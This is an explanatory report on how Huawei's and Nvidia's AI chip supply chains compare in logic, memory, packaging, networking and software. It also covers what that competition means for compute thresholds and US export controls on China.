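# Chinese and American-Led AI Chip Supply Chains and What Their Competition Means for Compute Governance

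## AI chips, training compute and how governments regulate through them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Most of the strongest AI chips come from one international supply chain. Nvidia, in California, designs them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. The United States began restricting sales of the most capable chips to China in October 2022. China is building its own supply chain around Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer.

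Developers of the most advanced models need tens of thousands of chips at once, so whoever controls the chips has some say over who can build those models. Regulating AI through its chips and data centres is called compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power a developer has or uses. The idea developed around a single supply chain, and a second one raises the question of how compute-based rules should treat a very large training run on chips that no foreign government controls.

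### What is inside an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that goes into a server. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, describes the package's three main parts in its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. The logic die does the arithmetic. Its speed depends partly on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology, which determines how densely transistors can be packed on the silicon. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic die, where they store numbers and supply them to it. The logic die and the memory both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, whose thousands of short connections carry far more data than a circuit board could.

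A single logic die can cover only about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in a package put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers therefore need large supplies of both logic dies and HBM. For Huawei, Epoch AI considers HBM, rather than logic dies, the part in shortest supply.

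Memory speed can limit how much of a chip's computing power is used. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and has become the usual yardstick, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, according to Nvidia, so the logic die can do roughly 295 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive. Any task that does fewer operations per byte leaves part of the chip idle.

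### Training and inference

Developers train a model by passing huge quantities of data through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. For a large model, training is one continuous computation across many linked chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte they read. In decode, they produce the answer piece by piece and must read the weights again for every piece. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and, for one user, supports one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. The H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so operators serve many users in one batch to avoid leaving most of that capacity idle. Huawei makes two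 versions of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950PR for prefill and the 950DT, with faster memory, for work that needs the bandwidth.

A training run uses far more compute than a single use of the trained model, but models are used a great many times. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went to running models, known as inference. Since then developers have built "reasoning" models that compute for longer before they answer. The AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact notes that this shifts still more compute to the period after training. A country's total stock of chips is therefore a poor guide to how many it has free for training. Most of those chips are already serving customers, and a government that wanted one enormous training run would have to divert some of them.

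### How to count compute

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. The total for a run is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how fast a chip computes when it never has to wait for data. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that assumes a technique for skipping zeros. The "dense" figure, which doesn't use the technique, is half as large. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because, in a run over tens of thousands of chips, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

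Take one H100 at 35% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

1 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,300 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10^26 needs about 33,000. The 35% is an assumption, but it is close to the 30% Sastry and colleagues used to estimate that a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4's estimated size, would cost about $100 million in rented H100 time.

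Because the four terms multiply, a developer with slow chips can compensate, up to a point, by using more chips or training for longer. However, adding chips increases the traffic between them, which lowers utilisation, and a run that takes twice as long may produce a model that rivals have already surpassed.

Analysts compare different makes of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

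The H100e is a convenient but crude unit because it ignores memory, software, and the size of the scale-up domain, the group of chips connected by a system's fastest network. Huawei's two Ascend 950 chips share the same logic silicon, so each counts as about half an H100e. But the 950DT reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, while the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected output, manages only 1.6. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software probably widens the real gap with Nvidia further. Peak speed can also be a misleading measure of growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when raw compute grew 2.6 times. H100e figures are therefore useful for order-of-magnitude comparisons, but not for determining whether a particular set of chips can train a particular model.

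### Why govern AI through chips

A finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and a single copy runs on relatively few chips. A government that waits until people are using a dangerous model may therefore never find every copy. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues argued that governments also need some control over development, and that compute is easier to control than the other things development requires (data, algorithms and skilled people). Their paper is now more than two years old and remains the standard statement of the case, which rests on four properties of compute.

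Large clusters are detectable. The paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and a building with such a large power supply usually shows up in satellite images. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its machines are computing.

Chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can cut off others' access, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public. They are also quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speeds. Finally, their production depends on very few firms. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI processors, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and ASML was the only maker of EUV machines.

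These properties let a government do three things. It can learn who is training large models, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report big customers. It can steer compute towards some users, as with subsidies for universities, and away from others, as with export controls. And it can enforce rules, perhaps through on-chip mechanisms, which are hardware or firmware functions that report or limit how a chip is used. Sastry and colleagues called this last idea highly speculative, and BlueDot Impact points out that nobody has tested such mechanisms at scale.

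The most serious technical objection is that training keeps getting more efficient. BlueDot Impact, citing Epoch AI, says the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. If that holds, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about an eighth of that in two years. The reply in the 2024 paper is that as long as bigger runs yield better models, the best models will still come from the few developers with the most chips. This seems right, but it only supports rules for monitoring the leading developers. A fixed compute threshold will eventually miss models with a specific dangerous capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because the compute needed for that capability will fall below it. Some narrow models need relatively little compute to begin with, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took less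 than 10^23 FLOP.

Other objections are political. A government with central control over compute could abuse its power over a resource that much of the economy needs. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would check compliance and how companies could trust those inspectors with trade secrets. That trust would be even harder to establish if the inspectors answered to a rival state.

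### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union has one in force under its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, as it stood in July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can amend the figure as technology changes. The developer of such a model must evaluate it and report serious incidents, among other duties set out in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

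The United States briefly had a threshold ten times as high. An executive order of October 2023, since repealed, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also required owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations *per second* in a single data centre, roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. People often confuse the first kind of threshold, a total, with the second, a speed. Bernabei and colleagues, for example, give the European threshold as a speed, though it is a total.

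Training-compute thresholds apply to developers under the laws of the places where they work or sell. The EU's AI Act therefore covers a Chinese company that offers a large model in Europe, whether it trained the model on Nvidia or Huawei chips. The Act would not cover a model that the Chinese state trained for its own use and kept in China, even if the training took far more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

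### The assumption of a single supply chain

A government can stop a training run abroad, rather than just ask for a report on it, only if every large cluster depends on a supply chain that the United States and its allies can close. Chinese chipmaking puts that assumption in question. Sastry and colleagues wrote that denying chips to China strengthens its incentive to build a wholly separate supply chain, and that success would weaken everyone else's ability to govern AI through compute. They also described a debate already under way in 2024, in which some critics thought Washington had acted too early and should have kept China reliant on foreign chips, while others answered that Beijing had been pursuing independence long before the export controls.

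If China could make enough advanced AI chips without the American-led supply chain, outsiders could still look for its data centres, which would need land and power. They could also estimate its compute, though with rougher guesses about how many chips its factories had produced. But the ability to withhold chips would pass to the Chinese government, since China's production is also concentrated in a few firms, such as SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, which are under its authority. It could still regulate large training runs on Chinese chips, but other governments would have to persuade it to do so.

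Huawei's leading chip of 2025 still contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The company's expected output this year, 880,000 H100e, is less than 4% of Nvidia's, but on paper it is more than 250 times what a 100-day training run at the European threshold requires. A country can therefore be far behind in total computing power and still have more than enough for a training run that foreign regulators would want to know about.

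### Two meanings of "centralised"

The word "centralised" can refer to who allocates the chips or to where they are located. A state centralises allocation when one authority pools chips that several companies would otherwise split. A hypothetical American "Manhattan Project" would do this by merging the leading AI companies into one effort. Physical centralisation means putting the chips in one place, which developers generally prefer because sending data between distant sites slows training.

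Chips can be concentrated at one site without the state gathering them, as when a private company fills a huge data centre with its own chips. A state could also gather chips for a single training run across data centres belonging to half a dozen firms. The repealed American rule on clusters counted only chips in a single data centre, so it would not have covered a run spread over several. With China, the main worry is allocation, so a centralised training run there means one for which the state gathers the chips, whether at one site or several.

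### Four positions

Those who want to deny China chips aim to preserve the American lead in compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 alone could narrow that lead until the United States had between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much compute as China. Those who favor sales believe that if China relies on American chips, it will invest less in rival ones and the United States will have more influence. In Beijing, supporters of replacing American chips see dependence on them as a weakness that Washington can exploit at will, and want Chinese developers to use Chinese chips even where those are worse. Supporters of agreed limits want both governments to cap the most dangerous AI development and let each other verify compliance.

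## How the Chinese and American-led chip supply chains differ

The case for denying, selling, replacing or capping AI chips depends partly on what each supply chain can already make. In both chains, a company designs the chip, a foundry prints the logic dies, memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packager joins the parts. The finished chips then need a network to connect them and software to use them efficiently. China has firms at every step. Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in networking. Its worst shortages are in dense transistors and fast memory, and many of its chips' unusual features are meant to compensate for them.

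### Design

In the United States, Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips in bulk but also design their own. China's largest designer is Huawei, which accounts for roughly 80% of the country's output of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Its domestic rivals include Cambricon, which specializes in AI chips, and Biren, which designs graphics-style processors like Nvidia's. The search company Baidu and the retail and cloud group Alibaba also have their own AI chips, Alibaba's through its subsidiary T-Head. All four are increasing production, and they compete with Huawei for the same small supply of Chinese memory.

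Huawei's weak point seems to be manufacturing rather than design. Epoch AI counts the company among the world's most capable engineering organisations, even though it is pessimistic about Huawei's chances of catching Nvidia this decade. Huawei falls behind because its designers are limited to what Chinese factories can print.

### Lithography and the foundry

A foundry builds a chip in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and chemicals then etch the pattern in. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193. ASML cannot sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC has to use DUV.

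With multipatterning, DUV can still produce lines finer than a single exposure allows. The foundry splits one layer's pattern across several masks, then exposes and etches the wafer once for each mask. Every extra pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so the foundry produces fewer wafers per day and more of them have faults. SMIC could push DUV further with more passes. Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive until after 2030, and that SMIC will not get past the equivalent of a 5 nm process before then.

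Transistor density is a better basis for comparing processes than names such as "5 nm", which are labels rather than measurements. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia will use for its next generation, Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre. SMIC's N+3, its best process in mass production, fits 113 million. Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950 and will use it for the 960. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%, to 137 million. Huawei will use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in 2028, by which time TSMC plans to be making 1.6 nm-class chips. On these plans, TSMC's density will stay about twice SMIC's through 2030.

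### Yield and the size of the die

A foundry also has to make dies that work. Flaws land on a wafer more or less at random, and one flaw in the wrong place can ruin a die, so a large die is more likely to fail than a small one. If D is the number of flaws per square millimetre and A is the area of the die, the share of dies that escape is

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI bases an example on the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, and assumes that 70% of these dies work. That implies about one flaw per 384 mm² of wafer. The table applies the same rate to larger dies. Its last column divides the area of a standard 300 mm wafer by the die area and ignores waste at the edges.

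| Die area | Example | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 phone chip | 70% | about 360 |
| 400 mm² | One of the two logic dies in an Ascend 950 | 35% | about 62 |
| 665 mm² | One of the two logic dies in an Ascend 910C | 18% | about 19 |
| 800 mm² | A die near the largest printable size | 12% | about 11 |

The Ascend 910C was Huawei's best chip of 2025, and many of its logic dies reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, and it shrank each die from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm². At the assumed defect rate, one SMIC wafer holds enough working dies for 31 Ascend 950s but only nine 910Cs. Each 950 contains less silicon, but the wafer yields twice as much working silicon.

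Epoch AI considers yield the likely reason for the change. The arithmetic supports that, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 70% yield for the phone die. If that yield were 85%, the two larger designs would yield 62% and 45%, and Huawei would gain much less by shrinking the die. The formula also doesn't account for flawed dies that designers can save by switching off the damaged part. But if SMIC's yields are close to those assumed, Huawei had a strong reason to accept a weaker chip so that it could make many more.

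### Memory

Nvidia buys its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, and a smaller one, XMC, have only begun to make HBM in quantity, and their products are about two generations behind. HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer has to grind memory dies down to tens of microns thick, stack eight or more of them, and connect the layers with vertical wires through the silicon. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, so Huawei can't simply order it from the Korean firms.

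This shortage probably explains why the Ascend 950 comes in two versions. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR, the version for prefill, uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in volume. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR also has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Slow memory reduces performance less in prefill, so Huawei can keep its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

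Even the 950DT comes in two versions, with 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory. Both read memory at the same speed, which suggests that the smaller version also has four stacks, but with eight layers each instead of twelve. Eight-layer stacks are probably what CXMT can make at present.

### Packaging

TSMC also does the advanced packaging for Nvidia. TSMC plans to offer packages with room for 5.5 of the largest printable dies in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. Larger packages let Nvidia put more logic and memory side by side.

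Packaging is a relative strength for China. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly there for decades, and firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have built up skill and scale. Huawei badly needs these firms because denser transistors will contribute little to its planned chip improvements, so most of the gains must come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

Each added part makes a package more likely to fail. If a packager attaches each part successfully 98% of the time, a package of six parts works 89% of the time, and a package of twenty only 67%. A failure also wastes good logic and memory, and the memory is particularly hard for Huawei to replace. When Epoch AI modelled Huawei's recent production, it assumed that 80% of packages worked.

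### The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300

The B300 is the strongest version of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. The table compares it with both versions of the 950, using Epoch AI's figures. Speeds are for calculations with 4-bit numbers, a compact format used mainly for inference. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
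| Peak 4-bit speed | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Operations possible per byte read | 1,250 | 500 | about 1,690 |
| Price | not estimated | $20,000 (assumed) | about $40,000 |
| 4-bit speed per dollar | – | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | – | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

The B300 does arithmetic almost seven times as fast as Huawei's chip. About a factor of two comes from size, since the B300's two logic dies are each close to the 850 mm² limit and Huawei's are less than half that. The remaining factor of more than three comes from denser transistors, better arithmetic circuits, higher clock speeds and a larger power supply.

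The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, and bandwidth is often the more relevant measure for decode. At the assumed 950DT price of $20,000, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but Huawei's price isn't reliably known. At $30,000, the 950DT would provide only two-thirds of the B300's bandwidth per dollar. The comparison also leaves out electricity and software.

The 950PR more closely matches the RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper Nvidia card that doesn't use HBM. The two have the same peak 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth.

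### Networking

Nvidia's current system, the NVL72, connects 72 chips in one rack. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, and the network is non-blocking, meaning all 72 can do this at once without slowing one another down. Data leaves the rack at only 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic within the rack.

Seventy-two B300s have a combined peak of 972 PFLOPS. Huawei would need 486 Ascend 950s to match that, and they would not fit in one rack, so it has extended its fastest network across many racks. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend chips in 16 racks, using optical links between the racks. The network provides 400 gigabytes a second per chip and is still non-blocking. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD (Huawei's term for a system of tightly linked chips) can in principle join 8,192 chips.

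Huawei can't build a non-blocking network of that size, so it uses a hierarchy. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups form the full system. Chips in the same rack have a short, fast path between them, but data moving between opposite ends of the system passes through several layers of shared switches, where it may have to wait behind other traffic. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte a second per chip is how fast a chip can send data into the network, not how fast the data reaches a distant chip. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the most useful measurement, the amount of data that can pass between the two halves of the system at once.

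How much this matters depends on the workload. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many small sub-networks and send each piece of text to only a few of them. When those sub-networks are spread over thousands of chips, each chip stores and runs less, and the messages between chips are tiny, so a network with many modest links is enough. Workloads that often move large amounts of data between distant chips are a poor fit for the hierarchy, unless the software can rearrange them to keep most traffic local.

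Large systems also need a lot of optical equipment, which uses power and breaks down. According to Huawei's annual conference release, *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), a conventional design for its forthcoming 4,096-chip Atlas 960E would need 48,000 optical modules. Huawei plans to use 5,500 units of a new type instead, which it expects will save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip, and double the time the system runs between faults.

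In the same release, Huawei says a 100,000-chip cluster made of 4,000-chip SuperPoDs would reach 2.75 times the utilisation of one made of eight-chip servers. That figure comes from Huawei's simulation, and eight-chip servers are a weak baseline when Nvidia sells 72-chip racks. The result supports the case for larger domains, but it doesn't show that a Huawei cluster would match an Nvidia one.

The size of the systems in use is also unclear. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs of the previous generation and that the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use. The Atlas 950 that Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. That is an eighth of the advertised maximum and the size of a single group in the hierarchy.

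Like Huawei, Google builds large domains. It connects 9,216 of its own chips in one system, where speed also depends on where the chips sit. Nvidia plans a 576-chip domain for 2028. It has had less need for a domain that large so far because its stronger chips can do more of the work within a rack.

### Software

A lead in software can increase a chip's output as much as a new generation of hardware. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

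Most AI developers use the programming tools and libraries in CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Huawei's Ascend chips are difficult to program, and DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run on them. CUDA's advantage has built up over years of use. The largest AI companies find bottlenecks when they push Nvidia's chips to their limits, and Nvidia then fixes those bottlenecks in its software or in the next chip.

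Huawei has tried to close the gap in both hardware and software. Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, which is efficient but leaves the programmer with a lot of work arranging the data. The 950 also supports CUDA's approach, in which the programmer writes instructions for a single thread and the chip runs many threads together. Supporting this takes up some space on an already small die, so Huawei evidently regards the difficulty of programming as a serious problem. It has also open-sourced much of CANN and is connecting Ascend to popular tools such as PyTorch.

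Export controls may help CANN improve, since Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have more reason to find and report its faults. Epoch AI thinks this could make Ascend improve faster than its specifications suggest, but it also finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei said at its September conference that training tests on the 950DT had gone well and that it expected many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027. Those training runs will test CANN much better than any public evidence so far.

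### Huawei's roadmap after September 2026

Huawei first published a roadmap for the 950, 960 and 970 in September 2025. A year later its rotating chairman, David Wang, brought part of it forward. The 960DT will come out in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is three quarters and one quarter earlier than planned. Tom's Hardware lists these specifications:

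| Chip | Due | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 PFLOPS | 14 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 PFLOPS | 28 PFLOPS | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

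The revision helps inference more than training. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, written when the first roadmap came out, lists the 970 at 4 PFLOPS for 8-bit numbers and 8 PFLOPS for 4-bit. Huawei has since raised the 4-bit figure to 14 PFLOPS but lowered the 8-bit figure to 3.6. Training generally needs more precise numbers than inference, so the 970's specifications now look slightly weaker for a large training run than they did a year ago.

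The earlier dates narrow the gap with Nvidia. Before the revision, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, which matches the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOPS to the Ascend 950's 2. If the 960DT arrives on time, the ratio will be closer to nine. The 960PR would reduce it to about six, even against Nvidia's higher figure of 50 PFLOPS for Rubin in inference. The 970 would roughly match the B300's 4-bit speed in 2028, but Nvidia plans to be two generations past the B300 by then.

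The 960DT's launch date is weak evidence of how many Huawei can supply, because the company may be able to make a small number long before it can make a large number. The chip is due to have twice the memory of the larger 950DT and more bandwidth than a B300, and to launch within months of Chinese firms starting to make HBM in volume. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei already admits it cannot meet domestic demand.

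### Stacking logic dies

Even if SMIC can't make transistors much smaller, Huawei can fit more of them into the same area by stacking one logic die on another. It calls its version LogicFolding. The manufacturer joins the two dies' copper pads directly, a process called hybrid bonding that allows far more connections than the solder bumps in ordinary stacks. According to techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, if the connections are as fine as the die's top layer of wiring, designers can divide a circuit between the two dies cell by cell instead of moving whole blocks. Signals that would have crossed the die on long wires can then take a short vertical path, which saves time and power.

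The Kirin 9050 Pro, the first product to use LogicFolding, went on sale this month in Huawei's most expensive new phone. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) describes it as the first mass-produced flagship phone chip to use the technique fully. The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut one open. According to *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi), the laboratory found an upper die made on SMIC's N+3 process and a lower die made on the older N+2, with each major block of the processor spread across both. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the lower die, and the space around them takes up 8% of its usable area.

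Huawei counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one, which gives 238 million per square millimetre. This isn't comparable with TSMC's figure for N3P, though it is higher. Huawei's count for its unstacked 2025 chip was 155 million, compared with 113 million for N+3, so Huawei must be counting differently. The gain also depends on the baseline. It is 54% over the 2025 figure, while 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian news report on the launch, gives 28% over the Kirin 9030 Pro.

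After Huawei announced the technique, the industry analyst Hutcheson (2026) wrote in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* that there was little new in it. Stacking isn't new, since AMD already sells processors with extra memory bonded to the logic. But splitting every major block across two dies goes further, and the teardown suggests Huawei has made it work on a phone chip.

An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. A phone chip uses about 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds, and all of that power has to escape as heat through a thicker package. Larger dies also lower the yield. At the flaw rate assumed earlier, two randomly paired phone dies would both work about half the time, while two 800 mm² dies would both work less than 2% of the time. A manufacturer can avoid much of that loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but not when it bonds two whole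 wafers together. Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on wafer bonding.

The first Ascend with stacked logic should therefore not appear until 2030. Tao, or Tau, is Huawei's name for a broad effort to cut the time chips spend computing and moving data, and LogicFolding is only one part of it. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) says the 970 and 980 will have the new "Tao" architecture, but this does not necessarily mean they will have stacked logic.

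Huawei expects its best chips to reach the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Such a chip would still use more power and cost more than one made on a real 1.4 nm process. Nvidia also plans to stack logic, reportedly in its 2028 Feynman generation, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. That would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times the density of Huawei's Ascend 970 from the same year.

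### Foreign parts and tools

A Chinese AI chip can depend heavily on foreign suppliers. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, to get around export controls, and it stockpiled Korean memory before the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect.

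The Ascend 950 should rely much more on Chinese suppliers. Its logic comes mainly from SMIC, and CXMT could supply all the memory for the 950PR. The source of the 950DT's memory is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of the 950DTs made in 2026 will use smuggled HBM, but it describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative.

Factory equipment is harder to replace. Chinese firms can still buy most of the machines they need for hybrid bonding from companies such as EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands, because export controls don't cover those machines. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

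## The case for keeping advanced chips from China

Supporters of denying China advanced chips see its dependence on foreign tools and parts as leverage that Washington should use while it lasts. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made this case at length in a 2026 report. The committee starts from the premises that the best AI needs ever more compute and that China cannot make enough of it. If both are true, withholding foreign chips preserves an American lead, which supporters value mainly for national security.

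### The argument, premise by premise

The Committee holds that the capability of the best models still depends on raw compute, and that China is short of it by orders of magnitude. It acknowledges that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have built competitive models with less compute by designing for efficiency. But developers with more chips can use the same efficient designs, so efficiency alone won't close the gap. Chinese companies also behave as if they need better chips. The Committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia hardware.

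The Committee relies on the Institute for Progress's October 2025 estimates of China's own production. The think tank put American and partner capacity for advanced logic chips at 35 to 38 times China's, after adjusting for quality. The effective advantage rose to 170 to 180 times when it accounted for yields, which it estimated at 5% to 20% for Huawei's Ascend chips and 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. It also estimated that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as China in 2025, and expected that ratio to fall to 70 in 2026.

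These estimates are more than a year old and probably overstate today's gap. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has smaller dies, which should raise yields, and the 950PR version apparently needs no HBM. Nvidia still produces far more than Huawei, but the expected fall in the HBM ratio shows how fast parts of the American advantage can shrink.

The Committee's best evidence that denial works is the control on EUV lithography machines. In 2019 the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep these machines out of China, and the Committee says China still can't produce 5 nm chips at scale. That control covered the whole country and came before any Chinese factory had a machine. Chip controls came later and were easier to get around, so they may not work as well.

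Supporters also argue that sales to China use up scarce components. TSMC's packaging lines are full and high-bandwidth memory is in short supply, so each Nvidia H200 that Washington licenses for China uses parts that could have gone into a chip for an American data centre. This argument holds only while the shortage lasts.

Advocates of sales reply that China will stay dependent on American chips if it can buy them. The Committee answers by quoting Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, also doubt that sales create lasting dependence. They conclude that the H200s help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, while Beijing continues to replace American technology.

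However, a lead in compute does not guarantee an equal lead in models, because developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. According to the Committee, the American developer Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The Committee wants to treat such copying as industrial espionage, in effect conceding that chip controls alone can't protect the lead.

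The security case for keeping a lead is that advanced AI has military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes most American export controls. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses of models that China could train on American chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP adds that Beijing systematically passes commercial technology to its military and intelligence services. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, said that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

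A lead could also buy time for safety work. A developer two years ahead could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be in front, while a developer two months ahead could not. The Committee doesn't make this argument, and its eight recommendations are about Chinese access to technology, enforcement and theft. The argument depends on American developers spending the extra time on safety. They also compete with one another, and export controls don't slow that competition.

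### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They required licences to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China, and restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. Nvidia then made chips for China that computed as fast as its best ones but exchanged data with each other more slowly, which kept them outside the limits.

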